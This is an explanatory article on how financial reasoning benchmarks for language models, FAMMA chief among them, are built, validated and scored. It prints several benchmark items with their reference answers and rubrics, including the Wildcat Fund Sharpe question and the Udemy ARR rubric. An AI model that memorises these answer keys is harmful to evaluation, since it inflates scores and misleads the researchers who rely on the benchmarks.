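# Financial reasoning benchmarks for large models, with FAMMA as the main case, and how expert-written financial questions are validated

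## What a financial reasoning benchmark contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Researchers give the same questions to different AI models, mark the responses and compare the results. Financial reasoning benchmarks use the kinds of problems found in finance courses, professional exams and analysts' work, such as pricing an option or working out how much a company could afford to spend on a takeover. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and reply in ordinary language. Many can also read images, which matters in finance because much of the information is in tables and charts.

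Researchers build these benchmarks partly for commercial reasons. *FINANCEBENCH* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) named the shortage of finance-specific tests as a key obstacle to the industry's adoption of language models. Several groups have since tried to fill the gap. FAMMA, named after the economist Eugene Fama, is a set of roughly 2,000 questions in English, Chinese and French, most of them from textbooks and course exams. *FAMMA* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the questions among eight subfields of finance. Every question in the first version came with at least one image, and about four in five of the images were tables.

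### One item, taken apart

An item is one test question together with everything supplied with it. Xue and colleagues print the following one in full.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | A sentence introducing data on the performance of "Wildcat Fund and the market portfolio" |
| Table | An image holding the figures for the fund and the market |
| Question | The risk-free return was 7%; calculate Sharpe's measure for Wildcat Fund |
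| Options | 1.00%, 8.80%, 44.00%, 50.00% |
| Reference answer | C |
| Rationale | (18 − 7)/25 = .44 |
| Labels | Easy; multiple-choice; portfolio management; English; image type: table |

Sharpe's measure, now usually called the Sharpe ratio, is the return a fund earned above the risk-free rate for each unit of variability in its returns:

Sharpe ratio = (R − R<sub>f</sub>) / σ

Here R is the fund's return, R<sub>f</sub> is the risk-free rate (the return on an asset with no risk), and σ is the standard deviation of the fund's returns, a measure of how much they vary around their average. Wildcat Fund returned 18%, the risk-free rate was 7% and the standard deviation was 25%, so the ratio is (18 − 7)/25 = 0.44.

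The reference answer is the answer that the benchmark treats as correct, and the full set of reference answers is the answer key. The rationale is the written explanation that accompanies a reference answer. A model taking the test sees neither. It also does not get the 18 and the 25 in words, and has to find them in the table. (In print, Xue and colleagues give the table only as a string of encoded image data, so a human reader meets the two numbers for the first time in the rationale.)

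The labels let researchers break a score down by subject, language or difficulty, but they don't affect whether a response is right. FAMMA's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, lists a few more fields. An item can hold up to seven images. Questions that share a context also share an identification number, and the Sharpe question is the second in its group. In March 2025 FAMMA's makers added a marker for items that need heavy calculation. They also publish LivePro, a newer set of 103 expert-written questions, but withhold its reference answers and rationales.

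One of the wrong options, 8.80, is the same 11 points of excess return divided by 1.25. This would be the fund's Treynor measure, a related measure of performance, if its beta (its sensitivity to movements in the market) were 1.25. The question writer probably took the wrong options from other performance measures that can be calculated from the same table. If so, a model that roughly remembers the form of these measures but uses the wrong row will get an answer that is among the options.

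### Why finance is more than arithmetic or recall

The arithmetic in the Sharpe item is simple. The slight difficulty lies in knowing which calculation to do and which cells to take the numbers from. The solver also has to choose a version of the ratio. CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* distinguishes an expected version, which uses forecasts of return and volatility, from a historical one, which uses actual returns. The words "during the sample period" in the question point to the historical version. The answer options are percentages, although most textbooks would write the ratio as a decimal, 0.44.

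A longer chain appears in FinQA (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of questions on company earnings reports. The paper's example uses a page from the annual report of Garmin, a maker of navigation devices, and asks how the number of shares vested changed from 2005 to 2006, considering the weighted average fair value of options. The page does not state the answer. The text gives the total fair value of the shares vested, $8,249 for 2005 and $9,413 for 2006. The table gives the average fair value per option, $9.48 for 2005 and $20.01 for 2006. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 870 for 2005 and 470 for 2006, a fall of about 400. This could mean 400 shares or 400,000, depending on the unit of the dollar totals, which the reader has to find elsewhere in the report. This is one of the harder FinQA questions. Only 14% of the questions need both text and table, and 59% take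 a single step of calculation.

Conventions cause much of the trouble in practice. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, list the ones that trip up models working on full financial statements:

- A *stock* is an amount at a date, such as inventory on 31 December, while a *flow* builds up over a period, such as a year's cost of sales. Inventory turnover divides a flow by a stock, so somebody has to decide whether to use the closing inventory or an average over the period.
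- Some reports give cumulative figures. To get revenue for the third quarter alone, an analyst subtracts the six-month total from the nine-month total.
- A group of companies may publish one set of accounts for the parent company and another, consolidated set for the whole group.

None of these steps is hard to compute. But a model that skips one produces a plausible number that has the correct units and represents the wrong quantity, and a reader who sees only the final figure is unlikely to notice.

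Other questions need no calculation. One FAMMA question includes a table of the orders waiting in a market, with many buyers and few sellers, and the model must decide whether a specialist, a dealer who keeps that market supplied, should hold more or fewer shares. The model needs to read the table and know how dealers behave, because knowing the definition of a specialist is not enough. Xue and colleagues removed questions that relied purely on memory or whose answers were obvious from the context.

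### Three kinds of source material

What a benchmark can test depends a good deal on its source documents. Company filings, the reports that listed companies must publish, contain real numbers in the form analysts see them, and answers can be traced back to them. In FinanceBench, Islam and colleagues pair each question with an answer, the passage that supports it and the page number. One question asks for Boeing's cost of goods sold in the financial year 2022, which was $63,078 million. Annotators, the people who write, label or check items, could add a justification where they thought it necessary. Of the 8,908 questions that Islam and colleagues sorted by type, 66% need numerical reasoning and 28% need only the extraction of a fact. Filings are messy, and benchmark makers sometimes simplify them. For FinQA, Chen and colleagues kept only pages with at most one table and left out any table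 longer than 20 rows. Tong and colleagues object to such cropping because much of the job is finding and lining up the right figures across whole statements.

Textbooks and exams cover theory that seldom appears in a filing, such as option pricing or portfolio choice, and many of their questions come with a worked solution. FAMMA draws mainly on this material. One drawback is that the questions can be far from practice. Tong and colleagues consider multiple-choice questions of this sort useful for probing factual knowledge but unlike practitioners' daily work. Another is that anyone, including a company gathering training data, can read a published textbook.

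The remaining source is professional work. Practitioners set tasks like those they do themselves, and the answer key has to be written from scratch. For example, *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) includes a question about how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions at the end of 2024, counting its cash, its short-term investments and borrowing of up to twice its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). The facts come from public filings, so the sources overlap. The practitioner chooses the task and states the assumptions in its wording. Without those assumptions, two competent analysts could reach different totals.

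Some projects put different kinds of material in separate tasks. CLEF's *FinMMEval*, a set of shared evaluation tasks for 2026, has one task of professional exam questions and another that combines filings with news in several languages.

### From FinQA to agent tests

- **2021:** Chen and colleagues published FinQA, with questions that finance professionals wrote about the earnings reports of large US companies.
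- **2023:** Islam and colleagues turned to "open book" questions in FinanceBench, where a system may first have to find the right passage among hundreds of public filings.
- **2024:** FAMMA brought in images, three languages and university-level theory, and its makers added the LivePro questions in February 2025.
- **2025:** Bigeard and colleagues tested agents, models that can search the web and a database of filings for themselves before they answer.
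- **2026:** *FrontierFinance* (2026), another benchmark for finance agents, followed in August.

### The CFA exams as a yardstick

Benchmark makers often describe difficulty in terms of the exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification. CFA Institute, the professional body that runs the exams, awards the charter to members who pass all three levels and have 4,000 hours of relevant work experience. Level I covers terms, concepts and formulas. It has 180 multiple-choice questions, with about 90 seconds for each, according to CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level I exam* page. Level II is also multiple-choice, but each group of questions is based on a vignette, a short case for candidates to analyse. Some Level III questions require a written response. Candidates must answer all Level III questions from the information in the vignette, according to CFA Institute's *Level III* page.

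The Sharpe item would fit easily within Level I. Xue and colleagues took that level as the minimum for FAMMA and matched their easy, medium and hard labels to Levels I, II and III. These labels are judgements and can be inconsistent. The 2024 paper twice shows a question about which of two manufacturers has more invested in current assets, with different company names but identical figures. The question is labelled medium in a caption and hard in the data listing. Answering it requires comparing two numbers, $92,616 and $70,101.

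Pass rates also don't reflect the levels' relative difficulty. CFA Institute's *CFA® Program exam information* gives ten-year average pass rates of 41%, 45% and 52% for Levels I, II and III. The rate rises as the material gets harder, most likely because only people who passed the earlier levels can take the later ones.

### Question formats and Pass@1

Benchmarks use the same two formats as the exams, multiple-choice and open questions. In an open question, the model writes its own answer, and a person or a program has to decide whether it matches the reference answer. A little over half of the questions in FAMMA's first version were multiple-choice.

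Multiple-choice options make grading easy, but they also change the task. A model guessing among four options has a one-in-four chance of being right. A model can also use the options to catch a mistake. If it forgets to subtract the risk-free rate in the Sharpe item, it gets 18/25, or 0.72, finds no such option and can try again. But the options do not always help. Xue and colleagues print a response in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, calculated a return of 10.4%, did not find it among the options and chose 8.33% as the closest, overlooking the option that none of the choices was correct.

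Benchmarks usually summarize results as Pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single attempt. A looser measure, Pass@k, counts a question as correct if any of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is never lower than Pass@1 on the same attempts, and it overstates how useful a model is to someone who can't tell which attempt is correct. Because models may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, Xue and colleagues ran each test three times in their 2024 experiments and averaged the results.

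### What has to hold for a score to mean anything

Pass@1 counts the model's answers that match the answer key. It measures financial reasoning only if the questions are sound, the reference answers are right, and the model has not seen the questions before.

A sound question can be answered from the material supplied and has one defensible answer. The Sharpe item would be unsound if its image showed another fund's table or if the figures were too blurred to read. Xue and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4o misread 18% as 16%, probably because part of the image had low resolution. The benchmark counts this as the model's error, though the source image was partly at fault.

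A wrong reference answer distorts scores in a way that is easy to miss. If the key for the Sharpe item listed B, every model that computed 0.44 would be marked wrong, and a model that confused the Sharpe and Treynor measures could be marked right. LivePro has only 103 questions, so each is worth nearly one percentage point.

Contamination, where a model has seen a question and its answer in training, usually raises scores because the model can give the right letter without any reasoning. Faulty items tend to lower a good model's score, so the two effects can partly cancel, and the total score won't show it. The Sharpe item may be contaminated by now. Its answer is in a public dataset and its full text is in the appendix of a widely available paper, so a recent model's choice of option C is weak evidence that it can work out a Sharpe ratio.

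## Building test questions from textbooks and exams

FAMMA-Basic is the part of FAMMA drawn from textbooks and courses, and it includes the Wildcat Fund item. Reusing course material saves a lot of work because the question, and often the solution, is already written. But a classroom question usually needs changing before it can go into a benchmark, and each change can introduce a flaw.

### How FAMMA-Basic came together

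Seven volunteer annotators, two of them with finance degrees, collected the questions. Their English sources included two textbooks, *Numerical Probability* and *Paul Wilmott on Quantitative Finance*, and quizzes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a free archive of course materials. The Chinese questions came from quizzes from Renmin University in Beijing, and the French questions from course quizzes on Scribd and Academia, two sites where people upload documents.

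Each question had to meet the CFA Level I minimum and come with a table or another image. The image requirement probably excludes most questions on ethics and regulation, which professional exams also cover, because those questions seldom need a table.

The annotators then rewrote what they had collected. The FAMMA paper describes the rewriting as substantial. It makes the benchmark less similar to copyrighted text and makes it harder for a model to recognise a question. Changing figures is risky, however, because other parts of the question have to change with them. If an annotator changed Wildcat Fund's return from 18% to 20%, the ratio would become 0.52, the options and the rationale would need new figures, and someone would have to redraw the table, which is a picture. Changing names is much safer. The two versions of the current-assets question have identical figures, which suggests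 that some of the rewriting went little further than changing names.

The team began with about 2,100 candidate questions and cleaned them in two stages. In the first, they found formatting faults in 8% and removed 4% as duplicate or irrelevant. In the second, they revised 13% of the explanations and removed a further 1% of the questions as too simple.

The 13% is the most informative of these figures because it shows that about one explanation in eight needed work, even though much of the material came from published courses. A revised explanation doesn't necessarily mean the answer was wrong, as the original may only have been unclear or incomplete. The percentages also count only the faults that annotators found. How many they missed depends on how well they could judge the questions, and FAMMA reports agreement between annotators as evidence of this.

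### Four different totals

The published counts of FAMMA-Basic do not match.

| Where the number comes from | Questions |
|---|---|
| FAMMA's website and the written description on Hugging Face | 1,935 |
| The data file on Hugging Face and most breakdowns in the paper | 1,945 |
| The paper's breakdown by language and its copyright statement | 1,975 |
| About 2,100 candidates, less the stated removals | about 1,996 |

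Rounding could explain the last row. If the team had started with 2,055 questions, removed 4.4% and then removed 1.0% of the rest, they would have had 1,945 left, and each of these figures rounds to the published one. The other gaps look like unreconciled numbers from different stages of the work. The downloadable data contains 1,945 questions, according to the file information that Xue and colleagues publish with it.

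None of this suggests that any answer is wrong, and the effect on an overall score is small. Ten extra questions could move it by at most half a percentage point, and thirty by about one and a half. A score for a single language could move more, because thirty questions are a larger share of the Chinese or French set than of the whole. The practical difficulty is reproducing results. A researcher whose score differs slightly from the published one can't tell whether the model behaved differently or the question set was different, unless the number of questions is reported for both scores.

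### Easy, medium and hard

Xue and colleagues define the difficulty label as a question's complexity, based on the reasoning it requires. The current-assets question has two conflicting difficulty labels, which shows that this definition can be applied inconsistently. In the data sample, the question comes with four images of financial statements and asks which firm has more invested and why.

The reference answer is only the firm's name, and the question is easy if that is all a solver has to give. The rationale also attributes the difference mainly to the firm's larger sales. If the solver has to explain the difference too, they must read several statements and choose among possible causes, so a higher difficulty label is easier to defend. Two careful annotators could therefore disagree about the label, depending on what they count as an answer.

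Test results are another way to check the difficulty labels. LivePro uses the same three levels. On its questions without heavy calculation, o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, correctly answered 95% of the easy ones, 80% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, which is the order one would want. But on the calculation questions, it correctly answered 25% of the easy ones and 36% of the medium ones. Each of these groups is small, so the reversal may well be chance. Models may also find different things hard than students do. Either way, the labels seem good enough to separate hard questions from the rest, but they are a weak basis for claims about the difference between easy and medium questions.

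### What changes when a picture becomes text

In March and April 2025, Xue and colleagues released text-only versions of both parts of FAMMA. They used optical character recognition to extract the text from images and added it to each question's context, so that models that can't read images can take the test. The FAMMA leaderboard marks these models with an asterisk but ranks them together with models that received the images.

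Converting a table to text removes the step of reading numbers from an image. In the text version of the Sharpe item, the model receives the 18 and the 25 as characters. It still has to pick the right cells, but it can't misread a blurred 18 as 16. If the OCR software makes that mistake, every model given the text version works from the wrong number and has no picture to check it against.

How often this happens depends on the material. For *SAHM*, a benchmark of Arabic financial questions, Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract text from a 1,264-page collection of Islamic finance standards. Experts compared a quarter of the result with the original and found an exact match in 98.7% of cases. The errors were in details such as spacing, punctuation and the small marks that Arabic uses for vowels, and none changed the meaning of a rule. This is a good result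 for running text, but errors matter more in tables of figures, where a single wrong digit changes the answer. *MultiFinBen*, a benchmark covering five languages, includes a separate test of extracting text from scanned tables and charts.

Charts are harder to convert to text. One FAMMA question includes a payoff diagram, which plots how much an option strategy earns at each share price, and asks which options would reproduce it. OCR can extract the numbers along the axes, but the answer depends on the slope of the line. The text version therefore lacks necessary information unless someone describes the line in words, which solves much of the problem for the test-taker. When o1 was given the picture, it mistook a lopsided payoff for a symmetrical one and gave the wrong strategy.

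*XFINBENCH* (Zhang, Cao and Liao, 2025) examined 100 GPT-4o responses to questions with images and found that 35 contained a mistake about where curves lay or crossed. Replacing the images with good text descriptions would hide this weakness. *XFINBENCH* instead converted tables to text for every model, kept charts as images, and left the chart questions out for text-only models. Those models' overall scores therefore cover a slightly different set of questions, but readers don't have to guess how much of a chart's information was lost in conversion.

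### XFinBench: one textbook question becomes several

Zhang and colleagues also changed their source questions far more than FAMMA's annotators did. They used the end-of-chapter questions and solution manuals from three textbooks: *Fundamentals of Corporate Finance*, *Options, Futures and Other Derivatives* and *The Economics of Money, Banking and Financial Markets*. Three annotators collected 2,018 questions, 343 of which include a table or another image.

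Many of these were no use as they stood. A question that asks students to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of options and forward contracts has no single answer to check against. Others ask for several numbers in a row. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o turn them into items with one clear answer each:

- For conceptual questions, GPT-4o wrote true and false statements. It made the false ones by, for example, replacing a word with its opposite or swapping the two things being compared.
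- For questions about applying a model or strategy, it wrote one correct option and two misleading ones of similar length and wording.
- For calculations, it split a chain of sub-questions into separate questions with one number as the answer to each.

This produced 6,227 items, about three for each textbook question. The team then prompted GPT-4o to check whether each item was correct and complete, and reports discarding 35.2% of them. That would leave about 4,035, but the benchmark has 4,235. The counts for the three types of task also add up to 4,235, so the mistake is more likely in the percentage, and 32% would fit. Even so, the team discarded about a third of the items, while FAMMA's annotators removed only about 5%. Questions that GPT-4o writes need more filtering than questions from a course, although the two teams also applied different rules.

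Splitting a question can remove its difficult part. In one published XFinBench item, Winnebagel, a motor home company, plans to add a cheaper camper and expects to sell 19,000 of them at $12,000 each. The camper should also raise sales of its ordinary motor homes by 4,500 at $45,000 each and cut sales of its luxury coaches by 900 at $85,000 each. A finance student should notice that the decision depends on all three effects, which add a net $354 million in sales a year. But the required answer is only the sales "due solely to" the camper, 19,000 × $12,000, or $228 million, so the other figures are irrelevant. The item therefore tests careful reading more than financial modelling, the ability it is supposed to illustrate.

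Worse, a question can lose information it needs. Another published item gives the price of a call option (the right to buy a share at a fixed price), the share price, two expected dividends and the interest rate. The task is to find the present value of the profit if the share ends above $30, but the item omits what the investor has bought or sold. The reference answer, $0.49, makes sense if there is also a put option (the right to sell) on the same terms that costs $3. The other figures imply a fair price of about $2.51 for such a put, so a trader who sells it for $3 and hedges the position keeps the difference. Most likely the put and its price were in a neighbouring part of the textbook problem and were lost when the problem was split. The item still passed the automatic check, and human evaluators rated nearly all items in the benchmark as complete.

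### FinMMEval: a test made from other collections

The organisers of FinMMEval's exam task drew mostly on existing datasets. In February 2026, *The CLEF-2026 FinMMEval Lab* (Xie, Elbadry and colleagues) listed six sources in six languages. In July, *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 1* (Xie, Dai and colleagues) reported that the final test covered four languages.

| Language | Source | Questions listed in February | Questions in the final test |
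|---|---|---|---|
| English | CFA-style practice questions | 600 | 200 |
| Chinese | Practice questions for the certified public accountant (CPA) exam | 300 | 200 |
| Arabic | Business and accounting exams | 873 | 200 |
| Hindi | More than 25 Indian exams | 500–1,000 | 200 |
| Greek | University courses | 268 | none |
| Spanish | Practice questions for EFPA, a European qualification for financial advisers | 230 | none |

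The English and Chinese questions in FinMMEval come from a dataset that Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled in *RealFin* from publicly available preparation material, deliberately leaving out real exam questions. Practice questions imitate the exam in topic and tone, but the body that sets the exam has not checked them or tried them out on candidates. Multiple-choice questions in the CFA exams also have three options, while only 29 of FinMMEval's 200 English questions do and most have four. A high score on this set is therefore a result on CFA-style practice questions and should not be read as a pass in the CFA exam.

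The Arabic questions come from real exams. Elbadry and colleagues collected ten business exams and eight accounting exams from several Arabic-speaking countries and used Gemini to extract the text from the PDF files. Two native speakers then compared the extracted text with the original questions and corrected it. This check catches copying errors, such as a misread digit or a broken list of options, but not mistakes in the examiner's own answers.

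In the February plan, Xie and colleagues say that financial professionals reviewed all the questions. They give no figures for what the reviewers corrected or removed, so the review is harder to assess than FAMMA's cleaning, which at least has percentages.

Combining collections also makes the languages hard to compare. Each language has its own questions, based on the rules and topics of its own exams. The Arabic material, for instance, covers how zakat, the Islamic charitable levy, applies to companies. Twenty of the Arabic questions also have only two answer options, so random guessing would get 27.5% of the Arabic set right, compared with 25% of the Hindi set. Xie and colleagues rank each language separately and warn against using the scores to compare how hard the languages are.

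### Copyright

Benchmark makers normally have to publish their questions so that other researchers can run the benchmark, but commercial publishers forbid this for material from their books. The rights notice in *Accounting*, a McGraw-Hill textbook (Marshall, McManus and Viele, 2020), is typical and bars readers from reproducing or distributing any part of the book. Exam bodies have a further reason to refuse, because they may want to reuse a question, and one that anyone can look up no longer tests what a candidate knows. Even a team that paid for a licence to use real exam questions might have to keep them private, which would prevent outsiders from checking the questions or the scores.

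FAMMA's makers rely on fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, and the makers argue that all four are on their side:

- *Purpose.* The benchmark is for non-commercial research, and the rewritten questions serve a new purpose, testing AI systems.
- *Nature of the source.* The originals are mostly factual and technical teaching material.
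- *Amount.* No single source supplies more than 5% of the questions.
- *Market.* AI researchers use the benchmark and finance students buy the textbooks, so it takes no sales from the originals.

The third point is weaker than it looks because the legal test is how much of the original work was copied, while the 5% is the share of FAMMA that comes from each source. Five percent of FAMMA-Basic is about 97 questions, which could be every quiz question in a course. The rewriting is a better defence, since copyright protects wording and not the underlying facts or methods, but it helps only where the wording actually changed. On the fourth point, the market that a court would consider may include more than students, because some publishers now sell licences to AI companies.

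Xue and colleagues describe FAMMA as research-only and prohibit commercial use, but they list it on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use. MIT OpenCourseWare, one of the main sources, lets people adapt its material only for non-commercial purposes. A company that finds FAMMA on Hugging Face could reasonably conclude that it may train a product on the dataset, including the questions taken from MIT's material.

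For XFinBench, Zhang and colleagues took textbooks and solution manuals from publicly accessible websites and told annotators to avoid sites that prohibit copying. However, a site without such a prohibition may still host a book without the publisher's permission, and being able to download a file does not give someone a licence to republish it. Dai and colleagues had a clearer legal basis because they used two sources whose licences allow academic use, but this limited them to practice questions. Newly written questions avoid most of these problems, and for LivePro, FAMMA's makers obtained written consent from the experts who contributed them.

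## Questions written by finance practitioners

Instead of adapting course material, a benchmark's makers can pay or persuade finance professionals to write new questions. A new question can't have been in the training data of a model that predates it, unless the writer copied it from somewhere. The writer can base it on a task from their own job, and the benchmark's makers can ask the writer what an unclear phrase means. But nobody has tried the question on a class of students, and there is no solution manual, so the writer and a few reviewers have to make sure that the question makes sense and its answer is right.

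### FAMMA-LivePro: seven problems, 103 items

Four experts produced LivePro. Xue and colleagues keep them anonymous but describe their backgrounds.

| Expert | Background | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | Engineering degree from École Polytechnique near Paris; more than ten years as an options trader at hedge funds | Problem 7 |
| B | Master's in applied mathematics from École Polytechnique; ten years in quantitative research and generative AI at technology firms | Problems 3–6 |
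| C | Master's in finance from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics; more than ten years in portfolio management | Problems 1–2 |
| D | Doctorate in mathematics from the University of Science and Technology of China | Checked every question |

The seven problems are templates, which the team expanded into full questions in English. Two annotators then corrected the formatting and added labels, and Expert D validated the result. Finally, the team translated the questions into Chinese and French and repeated these steps.

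LivePro has 35 items in English and 34 in each of the other two languages, so it has about 34 distinct questions. This fits the other published counts, nearly all of which divide by three. The exceptions (88 open questions, 34 easy ones, 46 with heavy calculation and 34 on fixed income) each leave a remainder of one, so the extra English item is probably an easy fixed-income calculation.

LivePro is better than FinMMEval for comparing a model's performance across languages because it repeats the same questions in each one. But this also means it has only 34 distinct questions. A model that can't price a particular option will probably fail that question in all three languages and lose almost three percentage points. The 34 questions also share seven starting points, four of them from Expert B.

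LivePro's subjects reflect its writers' specialisms. It covers derivatives, fixed income, portfolio management and economics, but not corporate finance, equity, financial statement analysis or alternative investments, which FAMMA-Basic covers. A model could therefore score differently on the two sets simply because the subjects differ.

The experts worked unpaid, and Xue and colleagues do not explain how they chose them or how many changes Expert D made. They describe all four as senior practitioners in quantitative finance, but Expert D's biography lists only a doctorate and a research specialism, stochastic control and optimisation. That background is good for checking a derivation but less obviously suited to judging whether a question resembles a portfolio manager's work.

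### BigFinanceBench: questions that AI tools had failed

Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger project in *BIGFINANCEBENCH*. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 52 writers and 12 reviewers produced 928 items. The team did the work at Rogo, which sells AI tools to financial firms. Two of the paper's authors now list OpenAI as their employer.

Most of the question writers are current or former investment bankers and private equity investors. Rogo found them through a staffing firm and professional networks, and paid them by the hour. Wang and colleagues required a background in high finance but report no minimum years of experience and no entrance test.

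Each item has a question, a reference answer and a rubric, a list of points that a good response should contain. The writers had to follow rules on three matters:

- *Difficulty.* Before submitting a question, the writer tried it on Rogo's own research agent and on at least one of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. It qualified only if Rogo's agent and at least one of the others failed. Reviewers wanted questions that were hard because they needed specialist judgement, such as separating Ford's lending business from its car business in a valuation. They turned down questions that asked for the same simple figure many times over.
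- *A fixed answer.* Any expert using a legitimate method should reach the same figure. The question had to refer to a specific date and state any assumption that was not obvious.
- *The rubric.* Each criterion is a yes-or-no check on one idea, with an exact value and period, and a grader can apply it without reading the others. It carries between 1 and 10 points.

The difficulty rule lets faulty items through more easily than sound ones, because if the writer's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail and the item qualifies. This makes the review more important. For each item, a separate finance expert independently repeated the calculation and audited the rubric, and the item passed between the writer and the expert until they agreed.

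The review records show substantive comments or edits on 81% of the items. The true share may be higher, because writers and reviewers sometimes replaced an earlier discussion with a closing "looks good". One reviewer handled at least 232 items, more than a quarter of the set, so that person's habits may have noticeably affected the benchmark.

Despite the rules, one published question is about whether the adjusted profit of Dayforce, a software company, was overstated "last year", with no year given. The rubric's answer is for 2024, so it is already wrong for someone who reads the question literally in 2026.

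### A worked item, from question to rubric

Another published question is about Udemy, an online course company whose business division sells subscriptions to employers. It asks how much the division's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, would grow from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026.

It gives the assumptions that new customers add $25 million and that the division's net dollar retention rate rises to the level Udemy reports for its large customers. This rate is the share of recurring revenue that existing customers still provide a year later, after upgrades, downgrades and cancellations.

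The question supplies neither the current ARR nor the large-customer rate. Both are in Udemy's results announcement for the third quarter of 2025, which gives an ARR of $527.2 million and a rate of 97%. The rest is short:

1. Revenue kept from existing customers: 527.20 × 0.97 = $511.38 million
2. Adding new customers: 511.38 + 25 = $536.38 million
3. Increase over the year: 536.38 − 527.20 = $9.18 million
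4. Growth: 9.18 / 527.20 = 1.74%

The reference answer is 1.74%. The rubric divides 32 points among nine criteria.

| What the response must do | Points |
|---|---|
| Find the current ARR, $527.20 million | 1 |
| Find the large-customer retention rate, 97% | 3 |
| Multiply the two to get retained ARR | 2 |
| Get $511.38 million | 5 |
| Take ARR from new customers as $25 million | 1 |
| Add it to retained ARR | 2 |
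| Get $536.38 million | 5 |
| Get an increase of $9.18 million | 3 |
| Get growth of 1.74% | 10 |

(Wang and colleagues print two values for the $9.18 million criterion, 1 point in the rubric and 3 in a marked example. Only 3 makes the total come to 32.)

Under these weights, an early mistake loses far more points than a late one. Udemy's overall retention rate was 93%, and a model might use that figure instead of the large-customer rate. It would then predict a fall of 2.26% and keep only 4 of the 32 points, because every later number would also be wrong. A model that makes a mistake only in the final division would keep 22.

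The rubric also favours the writer's own method. At 97% retention, Udemy loses 3% of $527.2 million, or $15.82 million, and gains $25 million from new customers. The net increase is $9.18 million, or 1.74%. This solution is complete and correct, but it doesn't calculate the $511.38 million or the $536.38 million. Under a strict reading of the rubric, it would earn 18 points out of 32, or 56%.

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues told writers to include a step only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would expect it in any perfect answer. This was a rule of thumb that they didn't test by asking experts. The two intermediate totals in the Udemy rubric would probably not meet it.

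### Finance Agent: from 537 questions to 927

Vals AI, a startup that evaluates language models, funded and helped write the first Finance Agent Benchmark. Bigeard and colleagues consulted seven experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity, who had at least two to three years' experience at firms such as Goldman Sachs. With their help, the team sorted analysts' work into nine categories. The three easy categories (looking up numbers, looking up descriptions and simple calculation) account for 282 of the 537 questions. Only 47 questions involve financial modelling.

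The experts wrote the questions, the answers and the steps for reaching them. If the same seven people wrote all 537 questions, they averaged about 77 each. A second expert then reviewed every question, and the team corrected or removed the faulty ones, though Bigeard and colleagues don't report how many were faulty.

GPT-4o drafted the rubrics from the experts' answers, and the paper's authors checked the drafts. This process could turn an expert's passing remark into a requirement. For example, one question asks how the gross profit per vehicle of Carvana, a used-car dealer, changed from 2019 to 2024. The expert gave the two figures and the growth rate, then added two reasons for the increase. The rubric includes both reasons as separate checks, although the question asks only how the figure changed.

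Vals AI's *News* page dates the second version to May 2026. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) page describes it as harder, with 927 questions aimed at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. The new version drops the easy lookup categories and adds others, including comparing the market values of similar companies, analysing the prices paid in past takeovers, and following how a company changes its disclosures from year to year.

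Vals AI discloses less about who made this version. It calls the questions "expert-reviewed" and thanks one expert by name, but doesn't say how many people wrote them, how it selected the writers, or how many reviewers checked each question. It has also made fewer questions public, with 27 (3% of the total) in the second version compared with 50 in the first. Vals AI has since replaced the second version with version 2.1.

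### BankerToolBench: simulating the job

Much of a junior banker's work is building spreadsheets and slides for other people to use, which short-answer questions leave out. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tried to include this work in *BankerToolBench*. They work for Handshake AI, which recruits professionals to create and check material for AI developers.

The benchmark has 100 tasks, each modelled on a job that the writer had done at a bank. The AI agent receives a request worded as a senior banker might put it, along with any files the task needs. It can also search company filings and a market-data service. In one task, the agent must build a spreadsheet showing how the software company Datadog's earnings per share would change if it bought PagerDuty, another software company, with cash, with shares and with an equal mix of the two. Tasks took human bankers five hours on average and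 up to 21 hours.

Unlike a live deal, the simulation provides all the instructions at the start. A client may change the financing the night before a meeting, and the banker then has to correct the spreadsheet, slides and memo so that they still agree. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they left out teamwork and guidance that changes during the task.

The paper gives the fullest account of contributor selection. The 172 bankers had at least two years' experience, passed an assessment and took a day of training in writing rubrics. Most were fairly junior, with 47% analysts, 38% associates and only 1% managing directors. The rubrics' standards therefore come largely from people who prepare this work, with less input from the senior people who receive it.

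At least four bankers worked on each task. One wrote it and produced a model solution, another reviewed it until both were satisfied, and two more could each send it back. The work took over 5,700 hours, or about 57 hours per task in the final set. Lau and colleagues mention that many drafts were left out of that set but don't say how many.

Even so, committees struggled to agree on rubrics. Different bankers noticed different flaws in the same work, and the rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly. The team eventually gave writers criteria drafted by a language model, target weights for each category and templates to fill in, which made the rubrics more uniform. Because this uniformity comes partly from the templates, it is weak evidence that bankers share a standard.

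### Few writers or many

Each of the 25 tasks in *FrontierFinance* involves building a complete financial model from scratch. Only two people, a former investment banker and an AI data specialist, developed the tasks, and a team of finance professionals then reviewed them.

| Benchmark | Items | Writers | People who checked each item | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMMA-LivePro | 103 (about 34 distinct) | 3 | 1 expert, after 2 annotators | How the makers chose the experts; what the validator changed |
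| BigFinanceBench | 928 | 52 | 1 | Minimum experience; number of rejected items |
| Finance Agent, first version | 537 | Probably 7 | 1 expert, then the paper's authors | Number of faulty questions |
| Finance Agent, second version | 927 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | How Vals AI chose the experts |
| BankerToolBench | 100 | Some of the 172 bankers | At least 3 | Number of rejected drafts |
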